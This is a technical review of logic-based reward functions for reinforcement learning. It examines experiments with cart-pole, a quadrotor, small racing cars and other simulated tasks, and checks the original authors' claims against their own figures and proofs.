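Over a complete episode, the speed requirement would barely constrain the cart. "Always eventually" would depend only on the last step, like the "eventually always" in Li and colleagues' first task, so the cart could drift for 499 steps and stop on the 500th. With a 15-step window, the cart has to be nearly still at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds.

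However, the formula differs from the hand-designed reward not only in its speed requirement but also in its limits, which tighten from 12 degrees to 2 for the angle and from 2 units to 0.5 for the position. The tighter position limit alone would reduce drift, because a cart that starts at the centre can't drift faster than 0.05 units per second for 10 seconds without crossing it. That is a quarter of the speed that the hand-designed reward tolerates. To separate the effects, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh would have needed to train an agent with a hand-designed reward of +1 inside the tighter limits.

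The paper considers a reward with stricter limits but argues that it would leave too few states with a positive reward and so lengthen training. However, the paper's logical reward has the same limits and is probably just as sparse for the cart. In this experiment, sums and products replace the usual minimum and maximum, following a scheme from *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues, 2015) that keeps every value between 0 and 1. A predicate counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and "eventually" becomes the share of the window in which a statement holds, so three steps out of four give 0.75.

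Under that scheme, if the pole and the cart are inside the tight limits, the reward for a step is the share of the remaining window in which the cart is nearly still. Otherwise it is 0, so a pole at 3 degrees gets the same reward as a pole at 11 degrees. The reward no longer measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying the formula, and Rodionova and colleagues left a more informative score for violations to future work. If the code followed their scheme, the argument against a stricter hand-designed reward applies equally to the logical one, yet training with the logical reward was fast.

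The speed threshold is also hard to meet. The code on docs.rs uses a force of 10 and a total mass of 1.1, so one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.18 units per second, ignoring the pole's reaction. Because the agent has to push at every step, the cart's speed can be between −0.01 and 0.01 at no more than every second step, even with a perfect controller.

In training charts covering 1,000 iterations, the agent with the logical reward kept the pole up for longer from early on. This is fair evidence for the logical reward, because the number of steps before the pole falls doesn't depend on either reward's scale and is what the hand-designed reward directly encourages. A likely reason is that the tight limits favour positions far from failure, whereas the hand-designed reward gives the same +1 whether the pole leans 1 degree or 11. If so, the advantage comes from the thresholds, which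 a person could add to a hand-designed reward in one line.

The charts show neither the cart's speed nor its position, so they provide no evidence about whether the logical reward stopped the drift that motivated it. The definition of the comparison reward is also unclear. In the abstract, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh describe it as +1 for each step with the pole within 5 degrees, but in the conference paper the limit is 12 degrees. They ran each experiment with several seeds and plotted 95% confidence intervals, but don't give the number of seeds.

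### The quadrotor and its borrowed reward

For the quadrotor, the agent sent commands directly to the four motors 200 times a second and had to fly to a randomly placed goal. The learning algorithm was PPO, which collects a batch of steps with the current policy and then changes the policy by a limited amount. The rival reward came from Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*:

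reward per step = −(0.004 × distance to goal + 0.0002 × tilt + 0.0003 × angular speed + 0.0005 × speed)

Hwangbo and colleagues used this reward to train a policy in simulation that then stabilised a real quadrotor after they threw it into the air upside down. In simulated waypoint tests, the quadrotor settled about 1.3 cm from its target. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh made one change to the reward, possibly by accident. They multiply the drone's angle by 0.0002, whereas the original multiplies *a*, the paper's symbol for the action, by that number.

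They also suggest that the four coefficients may have taken extensive experimentation to choose. But Hwangbo and colleagues report that they gave position the largest coefficient because it mattered most, and "roughly set" the others so that each term was about a tenth the size of the position term. The manual tuning that the logical reward was supposed to remove seems to have been light here.

The two studies trained under very different conditions:

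| | Hwangbo and colleagues | Balakrishnan and Deshmukh |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 0.01 s | 0.005 s |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Delay that cuts a reward's weight to about a third | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Stabilising controller added to the policy | yes | none mentioned |
| Training steps | 1 million per iteration | 1 million in total |

The change in the discount factor matters most for the hand-designed reward, because that reward depends only on the drone's current state. If a motor command produces an extra acceleration of 1 metre per second squared towards the goal, the drone is 5 millimetres closer after 0.1 seconds and 12.5 cm closer after 0.5 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.95, the larger gain hardly counts. This affects BHNR less, because its reward for a step already includes the closest approach during the rest of the window, up to half a second later. The drone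 could therefore have learned faster with the logical reward simply because that reward covers a longer period.

The formula for the quadrotor was:

always ((eventually, within 5 seconds, distance to goal ≤ 0.05 m) and (angular speed ≤ 5° per second))

Here Balakrishnan and Deshmukh returned to ordinary robustness with minima and maxima. The two requirements conflict because a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways. By a rough calculation, a drone that starts in a level hover and never rotates faster than 5 degrees per second can move about 3.3 m sideways and stop within 5 seconds. No policy could satisfy the formula for a goal further away. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh don't report the goal distances.

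### A half-second window for a five-second requirement

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines the horizon of an STL formula as the shortest signal length sufficient to decide whether the formula holds. When a formula joins several parts with "and", its horizon is the longest among those parts. Without the outer "always", the quadrotor formula has a horizon of 5 seconds, or 1,000 steps. The window is 100 steps, or half a second.

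Balakrishnan and Deshmukh describe no special rule for time limits that outlast the window, and the ordinary calculation just stops at the last available step. The reward for each step is then the smaller of two numbers:

- 0.05 − (the closest distance to the goal between now and the end of the window)
- 5 − (the angular speed now, in degrees per second)

A drone that starts 3 m from the goal and flies straight towards it at 1 metre per second arrives after 3 seconds, well within the formula's 5-second limit. But the reward for its first step is at most 0.05 − 2.5 = −2.45, because the drone is still 2.5 m away when the first window ends. Nearly every step of the approach gets a negative reward, which shrinks towards zero as the drone gets closer. Changing the limit to 50 seconds or half a second wouldn't change any of the rewards.

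The agent therefore trained on something close to a plain distance penalty with a weight of 1, plus a limit on spinning. This reward is sensible and will tend to make a drone hurry, but the main term of the hand-designed reward is also a distance penalty. The comparison was largely between two distance penalties that differed in scale and in how they combined distance with angular speed, so it provides little evidence about time limits in a logical reward.

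### Degrees, radians and normalised curves

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh acknowledge the problem with units that Li and colleagues had met with the gripper, and warn that it can make training erratic. The quadrotor formula has this problem. If the code measured angular speed in degrees per second, then for a drone 3 m from the goal, the spin requirement alone sets the reward whenever the drone rotates faster than about 8 degrees per second. In radians, the threshold is about 174 degrees per second, so distance sets the reward almost all the time. The unit therefore determines whether the agent first learns to stop spinning or to approach the goal, but the paper doesn't specify which unit the code uses.

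The difference in scale between the rewards also affects the evidence. Because the raw values differ so much, the quadrotor chart shows each agent's discounted reward over one million steps normalised to between 0 and 1. The curve for the logical reward rises faster and ends higher. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh conclude in one paragraph that the logical reward works "just as well" as the hand-designed one, and in another that it performs "much better".

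The chart can't support either statement, because each agent's curve is on its own reward's scale. Suppose a drone hovers 1 m from the goal while spinning at 100 degrees per second, and then learns to stop spinning but gets no closer. Suppose also that 0 on the chart is the reward before this change and 1 is the best possible reward. Leaving out the terms for tilt and speed, the same improvement looks like this:

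| Reward | Spinning | Not spinning | Best possible | Height on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | −0.0045 | −0.0040 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Logical, in degrees | −95 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Logical, in radians | −1.66 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh don't give their normalisation formula, so the real distortion may be smaller or larger. They also don't report how many flights came within 5 cm of the goal in 5 seconds, or how often each drone exceeded 5 degrees per second. These counts would have allowed a neutral comparison.

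One million steps is also very little training for this task. Hwangbo and colleagues used that many in a single iteration, and they needed about ten minutes of training, at less than ten seconds per iteration, before the flight looked good. That is more than 60 million steps. According to *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), their quadrotor was still unstable after 100 million steps and became steady at around 2,150 million, while a more sample-efficient algorithm needed 10 million. The simulators and algorithms differ, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they make it doubtful that either of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's agents could fly well by the point where the curves end.

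Balakrishnan and Deshmukh were more cautious in a poster about the same method, *Structured Rewarding using STL*. They wrote that the method doesn't guarantee a good policy for very complex systems, such as quadrotor dynamics. They also expected performance to suffer as formulas grow, because minima and maxima switch abruptly, and suggested smoother versions of both. Other researchers later re-tested BHNR against expert rewards.

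### Time limits in later work

Experiments from 2026 suggest that time limits are hard to learn from robustness even when the agent has a long memory. Bozkurt and colleagues trained agents on robustness computed at every step, in cart-pole and four simulated arm and hand tasks. Some agents received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the relevant signal as part of their state, and others had a neural network with its own memory. The simpler specification required the agent to visit one region, then another, and always stay inside safe limits. The harder one also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The agents trained on robustness did substantially worse with this time limit.

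Agents whose reward came from an automaton that tracks progress through the formula and elapsed time learned to satisfy the harder specification in nearly all test episodes. Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' own rewards, so the experiment compares logical rewards only with one another.

*Video2STL* (2026), a robot-learning method, keeps the window and addresses both weaknesses in the quadrotor experiment. It leaves any formula that needs more time than the window covers out of the windowed reward and tracks progress on it with a separate monitor. This rule would have kept the 5-second requirement out of a half-second window. The method also divides each formula's robustness by a scale specific to that formula, squeezes the result to between −1 and 1, and averages over the formulas, so a spin measured in degrees can't outweigh a distance measured in metres just because its numbers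 are larger. However, averaging lets a drone make up for spinning too fast by getting closer to the goal, which the minimum in the original formula was meant to prevent.

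## One-tenth-scale racing cars: safety ranked above target above comfort

HPRS keeps the requirements separate and ranks them, whereas the TLTL reward and BHNR both join every requirement into one formula and compute its robustness. The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order of priority, and a fixed rule turns the sorted list into a reward at every step. Berducci and colleagues put the first version of the paper online in October 2021 and revised it a year later, and the journal version followed in February 2025.

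Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks. Two of the tasks use a one-tenth-scale racing car, and for these they also ran the trained policies on physical versions of the car. The driving results below come from the 2025 journal version.

### Seven requirements and four operators

In the main driving task, the car has to drive one lap of a closed track, and the policy sets its speed and steering angle. The seven requirements are:

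1. never touch the walls;
2. complete a lap within the time limit;
3. stay near the centreline;
4. drive above a minimum speed;
5. drive below a maximum speed;
6. keep the steering angle small;
7. change the commands smoothly.

These requirements can conflict. A car that always drives above the minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall on a tight bend. Berducci and colleagues resolve such conflicts by ranking the requirements. Safety comes first because a crash spoils the whole episode, completing the lap comes second because it is the purpose of the task, and the other five requirements rank below both.

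The designer writes each requirement as a predicate p with one of four operators in front, and the operator decides its class:

- "ensure p" (safety) means that p holds at every step.
- "achieve p" (target) means that p holds at one step or more.
- "conquer p" (target) means that from some step on, p holds until the end.
- "encourage p" (comfort) means that p should hold as often as possible, but the requirement counts as satisfied whatever happens.

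"Ensure", "achieve" and "conquer" match "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" in temporal logic. "Encourage" has no such counterpart, since no behaviour can violate it. A task can have any number of safety and comfort requirements but only one target. For the car, "ensure" applies to avoiding the walls, "achieve" to completing the lap and "encourage" to the other requirements. "Conquer" suits tasks such as landing a spacecraft, where the robot has to reach the goal and stay there.

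The designer chooses the thresholds but doesn't enter any weights. The appendix of the 2022 preprint by Berducci and colleagues sets the comfortable speed at 2.0 to 3.5 metres per second. It limits the steering command to 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and the change between two successive commands to 0.25.

### The potential for one state of the car

HPRS gives each requirement a score between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A target or comfort requirement also scores 1 if it holds, but otherwise its score falls in proportion to the shortfall:

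score = 1 − (shortfall) / (largest possible shortfall)

The potential Ψ then combines the scores. With one safety requirement, as in the solo driving task, it is

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × C,

where S is the safety score, T the target score and C the sum of the comfort scores. If there are several safety requirements, the first term is the sum of their scores, and their product takes the place of S in the other two terms.

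Suppose the car is halfway round the track and enters a bend at 1.5 metres per second with a steering command of 0.4. It is clear of the walls, near enough to the centreline, and has just changed its commands by 0.2. The worst possible case for the minimum-speed requirement is a standstill, and for the steering-angle requirement it is full steering.

| Requirement | Class | Shortfall | Largest shortfall | Score |
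|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the walls | safety | none | – | 1 |
| Lap complete | target | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Near the centreline | comfort | none | – | 1 |
| Speed at least 2.0 | comfort | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Speed at most 3.5 | comfort | none | – | 1 |
| Steering at most 0.1 | comfort | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Command change at most 0.25 | comfort | none | – | 1 |

The comfort scores add up to 4.42, so Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.42 = 3.71.

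At each step the agent receives the change in Ψ, plus 1 if the step completes the lap. If the car drives another 1% of the track the same way, Ψ rises by 0.01 × (1 + 4.42), or about 0.054. If all its comfort scores were 0, the same progress would earn 0.01. Reducing the steering command to 0.1 adds 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17. If the car touches the wall, Ψ drops to 0 and the agent loses 3.71. The designer doesn't have to choose this penalty, which equals all the shaping reward earned so far plus the starting potential.

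If robustness were the reward, correcting the steering would not raise it here. Robustness is the worst of the seven margins, which is −0.5 for both the lap and the minimum speed, while the steering margin is −0.3. HPRS adds the comfort scores, so a poor score on one doesn't cancel an improvement in another.

The multiplication creates another kind of masking, this time on purpose, in which a lower class has no effect while a higher class scores 0. The penalty for swerving therefore grows from zero at the start line, where lap progress is 0, to its full size just before the finish. This is a strange way to put comfort second, because the weight on comfort depends on how far round the car is and not on whether comfort gets in the way of finishing.

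The potential also doesn't rank the lap above comfort in every comparison. A car halfway round with perfect comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4.0, whereas a car 90% round with no comfort has 1.9. There are five comfort requirements and only one lap, so comfort can contribute up to 5 of the maximum 7.

The bounds still need some tuning. If the designer set the largest speed shortfall to 4 metres per second instead of 2, the car at 1.5 metres per second would score 0.875 instead of 0.75, and the reward gained by speeding up to 2.0 would halve. The bound therefore works like a weight in a hand-designed reward, but it has a physical meaning, so a designer can often determine it from the machine without trial training.

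A car 1 cm from the wall gets the same safety score as a car in the middle of the track, and only the centreline requirement gives the agent any signal before contact.

### What the proof covers

The reward without shaping, or base reward, is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise. Berducci and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the best policy for this base reward unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Without a discount, Q(s, a) is the average of R + max Q(s′, a′), where R is the base reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtracting Ψ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting Ψ(s′) on the right, gives

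Q(s, a) − Ψ(s) = average of [R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) + max(Q(s′, a′) − Ψ(s′))].

This equation has the same form as the original, with the shaped reward in place of R, so Q − Ψ gives the action values in the shaped task. Ψ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

The guarantee doesn't cover the full ranking of safety, target and comfort. It only preserves the best policy for a base reward that rewards only finished laps. That reward doesn't include comfort, and a crash matters only because the car fails to finish a lap it would otherwise have finished. By this standard, a policy that finishes 75% of its laps and crashes in the rest is better than one that finishes 73% and never crashes.

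The proof also leaves out the end of the episode. The result of Ng and colleagues needs a potential of zero in every terminal state, and HPRS satisfies this after a crash but not after a completed lap, where Ψ is between 2 and 7. At the start line Ψ is 1, since the lap has not begun. If the code uses the formula as printed, the undiscounted totals are:

| How the episode ends | Total reward |
|---|---|
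| Crash | −1 |
| Time runs out at a fraction L of the lap | L × (1 + C) |
| Lap complete | 2 + C |

C is the sum of the comfort scores at the last step. A gentle car that has covered 90% of the track when time runs out, with C = 4.8, gets about 5.2. A rough car that completes the lap with C = 2 gets 4, so an unfinished lap can earn more than a finished one. A car that finishes gently scores higher than both, so this matters only if the agent has trouble driving gently and still finishing in time.

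The guarantee also fails because HPRS leaves the discount factor out of its shaping term, although training uses a factor of 0.99, the value Berducci and colleagues list for both driving tasks in the journal version. At every step, the agent therefore receives the correctly shaped reward plus 0.01 × Ψ(s′), or 1% of the current potential. This gives it up to 0.07 in extra reward per step for being safe, far along the track and comfortable.

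The missing factor had a tiny effect in the first section's three-state example, but its effect over a lap is large. Suppose two cars each complete a lap in 200 steps at constant speed. One has a perfect comfort sum of 5 throughout, and the other has a sum of 2 until the last step, when it reaches 5. Without a discount, both earn 6 from shaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first earns 2.60 and the second 1.71. The gap of 0.89 is more than six times the discounted value of finishing the lap, which is 0.135.

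The mismatch probably helps, because it gives the agent a lasting reason to drive comfortably. If the theorem applied, the agent would have no such reason. But the claim that shaping can't change the best policy then doesn't hold for the training that produced the results.

A smaller gap between theory and experiment is that the proof assumes the agent observes the full state, whereas in the experiments it observes 64 laser distances, its own speed and its last three actions. The potential depends on how far round the lap the car is, which the agent can only estimate from the shape of the walls.

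### A yardstick with the same ranking

The score from the first section gives an episode 1 point for safety, half a point for the target and up to a quarter point for comfort, averaged over the comfort requirements. A car that drives safely, completes the lap and meets its comfort requirements 60% of the time scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.65.

Berducci and colleagues prove that, with these weights, an episode in a higher class always scores higher than one in a lower class. An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, a safe one without a completed lap at most 1.25, and a safe lap at least 1.5.

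HPRS doesn't train on this score, but it uses the same requirements, thresholds and order of priority. The score is therefore closer to HPRS than to the expert reward.

The proof also concerns single episodes, while the learning curves show averages. A car that stands still near the centreline with its wheels straight breaks only the minimum-speed requirement and scores 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2. The policies trained on the expert reward also average about 1.2, because they completed a safe lap in 74% of solo episodes and crashed in the rest. Most people would prefer the cars that sometimes finish, at least in simulation. On a real road the parked car might be the better choice, and the score is based on that view.

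### The driving results

The simulator, racecar_gym, reproduces the small car along with its laser scanner and motors. The solo task uses two tracks, one narrow and twisting (21.25 m) and one with long straights and right-angled bends (51.65 m). In a second task, the car follows another vehicle around a 13.5 m track. A simple gap-following controller drives the leader at 1.25 to 1.75 metres per second. The requirements on speed and the centreline no longer apply in this task. Instead, the car must avoid hitting the leader and, for comfort, keep its distance between two limits.

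Every policy trained for one million steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 28 hours of driving. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from both stored and new experience. Berducci and colleagues tuned its settings with each environment's original expert reward and kept them for the other rewards, which should favour the expert reward if it favours any.

Besides the expert reward, the experiments compared HPRS with two weighted sums of the same requirements. One gave every requirement a weight of 1, and the other gave 1 to safety, 0.5 to the target and 0.25 to comfort. Both sums mix the two kinds of reward, because the requirements come from the specification but a person sets the weights. If they use the same scores as HPRS, correcting the steering in the earlier example adds 0.33 with equal weights and 0.08 with decreasing weights, wherever the car is on the track.

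For each reward, ten seeds gave ten policies, and each drove 50 test episodes.

| Task | Reward | Safe | Safe and lap complete | The same, weighted by comfort | Yardstick (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Expert | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Solo | Sum, equal weights | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Solo | Sum, decreasing weights | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Solo | HPRS | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
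| Following | Expert | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Following | Sum, equal weights | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| Following | Sum, decreasing weights | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| Following | HPRS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.61 |

The last column is calculated from the three before it. It leaves out any comfort score from episodes without a completed lap, which could add as much as 0.08. Berducci and colleagues also re-tested the TLTL reward and BHNR on these tasks, and both did worse than HPRS.

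On the solo task, cars trained with the expert reward and with HPRS complete the lap in almost the same share of episodes, 74% and 73%. With the expert reward, about 26% of episodes end in a crash and the rest in a completed lap. With HPRS, only 3% end in a crash, and in another 24% the car drives safely but doesn't finish in time. The two are nearly equal on the base reward that the proof is about, but HPRS scores much higher on the yardstick, which gives a full point for a safe failure.

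Fewer crashes are a real benefit for a physical car, regardless of the evaluation metric. But the weighted sums bring the same benefit, with crash rates of 1% and 4%. The expert reward's advantage on this task therefore probably comes from the list of requirements, with little or nothing added by ranking them through multiplication.

When the car follows another, the ranking seems to matter more. Cars trained on the two weighted sums crash in 26% and 18% of episodes, while those trained with HPRS almost never crash. Berducci and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of fixed weights. They tried only two settings, though, whereas Li and colleagues had searched a grid of weights for their distance reward. Both settings were reasonable guesses, and HPRS needed no guess, but other fixed weights might still match it.

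The expert reward does nearly as well as HPRS at following, with 97% safe laps, possibly because the slow leader keeps the car behind it from racing into a bend. Neither the journal article nor the preprint's appendix gives the formula of the expert reward for driving, so the reward's weakness in the solo task is hard to explain. If it mainly rewards progress along the track, it would encourage the fast, risky driving that the results suggest.

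Even the difference in solo crashes is less certain than 500 episodes per reward would suggest. Episodes from the same policy tend to fail together, so the effective sample is ten training runs per reward. If the expert reward's crashes came mostly from three bad runs, the comparison would be three failed runs against none. If three failures were distributed at random among the twenty runs, all three would be on the expert reward's side about one time in ten. The journal article does not report how these crash rates vary across seeds.

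Berducci and colleagues report that their learning curves show faster convergence for HPRS, and performance at least as good as the expert reward's in every task. But according to the notes that accompany their code, as copied on the Ecosyste.ms index page *reward_shaping*, agents trained with HPRS and with the default rewards perform comparably. The default reward is described in the notes as engineered "in most" of the environments, so it is unclear whether anyone engineered the driving reward with much care.

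### What the comfort requirements changed

To test whether the comfort requirements, the lowest class, have any influence, Berducci and colleagues trained HPRS again without them and measured how much of the time each one held.

| Task | Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Near the centreline | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Solo | Above minimum speed | 0.48 | 0.89 |
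| Solo | Below maximum speed | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Solo | Small steering angle | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Solo | Smooth commands | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Following | Minimum distance | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Following | Maximum distance | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Following | Small steering angle | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Following | Smooth commands | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Without comfort requirements, the solo car spent 64% of its time above 3.5 metres per second. Its top speed varied at random between 3.5 and 4.0 in training, so it was driving close to its limit. Its commands also changed far more abruptly. The remaining two requirements, safety and target, allow this, though a designer would hardly want it.

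With comfort requirements, the car slowed down, and the share of time above the minimum speed fell from 0.89 to 0.48. Berducci and colleagues write that comfort requirements had a positive effect in all the tasks, which is true of the overall average but not of this requirement. The share of time below the maximum comfortable speed rose from 0.36 to 0.99. Since the car can't be too slow and too fast at once, the share of time within the comfortable range nearly doubled, from 0.89 + 0.36 − 1 = 0.25 to 0.48 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.47. When the car was outside that range, it was now almost always too slow.

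The slower driving could also explain the unfinished laps. The journal settings allow 300 steps, or 30 seconds, so a car on the longer track must average about 1.7 metres per second to finish. The HPRS car drives below 2.0 metres per second about half of the time. Cars trained with either weighted sum, which includes the same comfort requirements, leave a similar share of safe laps unfinished, while cars trained with the expert reward leave none. However, the preprint's appendix gives a limit of 2,500 steps instead of 300. If these are the simulator's internal steps of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 25 seconds and slow driving could still be the cause. If they are the car's decisions, the cars had plenty of time and must have failed to finish for some other reason.

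Berducci and colleagues conclude that HPRS improves comfort without compromising safety or the target. Their ablation, which removes the comfort requirements, can't support the claim about safety and the target, because they report only the comfort shares for the policies without those requirements. The rates of crashes and completed laps for those policies would show whether the car completed fewer laps because of the gentler driving.

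In the car-following task, the car kept a comfortable distance for about the same share of the time with the comfort requirements (0.45) as without them (0.46), calculated the same way. The direction of the error did change, and the labels suggest that the requirements made the car follow too closely. But the preprint's appendix lists the minimum distance as −2.0 m and the maximum as −1.5 m, as if positions behind the leader were negative. In that case, meeting the "minimum" means being no more than 2 m behind, and the comfort requirements made the car stay too far behind. This reading fits the slower driving in the solo task better, though the safety requirement in the journal version treats the distance to the leader as positive.

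The comfort figures also don't agree between the two experiments. When following, HPRS completes a safe lap in 99% of episodes, so its comfort-weighted rate of 0.46 should be close to its average comfort, but the four comfort shares in the ablation average about 0.62. Berducci and colleagues don't explain the difference, so small gaps in comfort between rewards shouldn't carry much weight.

The changes in steering and smoothness are the most useful part of the result. Steering stays within its limit only 27% of the time, so the threshold of 0.1 was hard to meet on these tracks, but the score still rewards each reduction towards it. Commands are smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%. A motor can't follow commands that jump between extremes at every step, and Berducci and colleagues argue that the smoother policies are the ones that can move to a real car.

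### The cars on a real track

The real vehicles come from F1TENTH, a research platform built on off-the-shelf model racing cars. Each has a laser scanner with a 270-degree field of view and a 10 m range, and a small on-board computer that runs the policy ten times a second. The motor controller provides a noisy estimate of the car's speed. Berducci and colleagues built the narrow track in their laboratory, mapped it with the car's sensors and imported the map into the simulator for training. They trained the solo policy on both tracks but ran it on the real car only on the narrow one. They trained and ran the car-following policy on the same 13.5 m loop.

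Berducci and colleagues randomly varied the simulated car during training to prepare the policies for the difference between simulator and reality. They changed how strongly the steering and motor responded, the top speed and the noise in the speed reading. This technique, called domain randomisation, is common in robotics. In the abstract, they credit the ranked requirements with easing the move to real cars "without any domain adaptation", but elsewhere in the article they say they used this randomisation for domain adaptation. The runs on real cars can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the randomisation.

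The solo car completed a full lap, which Berducci and colleagues show as a series of positions along the track. A video shows it driving smoothly and following a leader at a distance. They don't report how many runs they made, how often the car touched a wall, or how its speed and steering compared with the simulation. They also give no success rate, or even a count like the one Li and colleagues gave for their ten placements of toast. The demonstration shows that a policy trained with a logical reward can drive a small real car round a track it has practised on.

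They also did not report running the real cars with any rival reward. The most informative rival would have been HPRS without comfort requirements, since they argue that comfort makes the transfer possible. The expert reward would have been the natural test for the 26% of simulated episodes that ended in a crash. The code includes agents already trained with the expert reward, so running one on the same track would have needed no further training.

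## The earlier logical rewards re-tested against expert rewards

Berducci and colleagues also trained policies with the TLTL reward and with BHNR on the two driving tasks and six others. On all eight tasks, policies trained with either reward completed their task safely less often than policies trained with the expert reward. These results contradict both original papers. Li and colleagues had found the TLTL reward about as good as a tuned distance reward on one task and better on the others, and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh had reported that BHNR did at least as well as the reward they compared it with.

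The six tasks outside driving all take place in simulation:

- A cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal area without dropping it. An obstacle hangs above the track, so the cart has to tilt the pole to get it underneath.
- A lunar lander has to set down on a pad and stay there, with an obstacle floating above the pad.
- A two-legged walker has to reach the end of a field without falling. One version has flat ground, and the other, called hardcore, has holes and obstacles.
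- A four-legged "ant" with eight joints has to walk to a goal position.
- A humanoid with 17 joints has to do the same.

As with the cars, ten seeds gave ten policies per reward, and each policy ran 50 test episodes. In each cell below, the first number is the share of episodes that met every safety requirement, and the second is the share that also reached the target.

| Task | Requirements | TLTL | BHNR | Expert | HPRS |
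|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 5 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Lunar lander | 5 | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Walker, flat | 6 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Walker, hardcore | 6 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Solo driving | 7 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.73 |
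| Car following | 7 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Ant | 6 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 7 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.74 |

Agents trained with the TLTL reward completed some episodes on three tasks, and those trained with BHNR did so on only one. Agents trained with HPRS, which starts from the same requirements, reached the target safely in at least 73% of episodes on every task. So the requirements were usable, and the problem is how TLTL and BHNR turn them into a reward.

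### Policies that stay safe and never finish

On the lander, the hardcore walker, the ant and the humanoid, policies trained with the TLTL reward were safe in 92% to 99% of episodes but never reached the target. Safety alone is an easy standard here. To be safe, the humanoid only has to keep its torso above a minimum height, which it can do by standing still. The lander only has to avoid the obstacle and stay within the sideways limits of the world, and it has infinite fuel, according to the appendix of the preprint by Berducci and colleagues. A lander that hovers until time runs out is therefore safe, and by the printed list of requirements, a lander that comes down hard beside the pad is also safe.

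Berducci and colleagues blame masking and late reward. The solo driving task shows how the two can combine, although its cars mostly failed in a different way.

The TLTL reward joins all seven requirements with "and", so it equals the lowest of their seven margins over the whole episode. The published description doesn't explain how the formula handles "encourage", which no behaviour can violate. Suppose it became "always", so the car must keep its steering command within 0.1 at every step. Suppose also that each margin is divided by its largest possible shortfall, so the worst violation scores −1.

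An untrained policy steers roughly at random, so in 300 steps it will almost certainly give at least one command close to full lock, which puts the steering margin near −1. The reward is then about −1 whether the car hits a wall, parks or completes the lap, because the other six requirements can't raise the minimum or push it much lower.

The only difference left between these episodes is when the reward arrives. The discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a late penalty:

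| Episode | Last step | Robustness | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a wall | 40 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Completes the lap | 200 | −1 | −0.13 |
| Parks until time runs out | 300 | −1 | −0.05 |

Parking is the best choice, better than completing the lap. The calculation assumes that the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a true end of the episode, which some implementations don't. Li and colleagues' simulated arm couldn't gain by delaying, because all its episodes had the same length and its algorithm didn't discount future rewards.

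The walkers had even less incentive to finish. Their printed target is that the distance to the goal equals 0, so the target margin is at most 0, even after a perfect run. With the same scaling, and leaving comfort aside, a walker that stands still for all 500 steps scores −1, which the discount shrinks to −0.007, so a perfect run gains only 0.007 over doing nothing. A walker that falls at step 200 after covering 60% of the course scores −0.4, or −0.054 after discounting, about eight times the penalty for standing still.

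This fits the two walker results. On flat ground, where walking is less risky, the TLTL policies finished in 45% of episodes, which could mean that four or five of the ten seeds learned to walk and the others didn't. No policy finished the hardcore course.

### Policies that crash

With the TLTL reward, the solo car crashed in 62% of episodes. When it didn't crash, it usually completed the lap (32% of all episodes), which suggests it was racing, but masking can also explain this.

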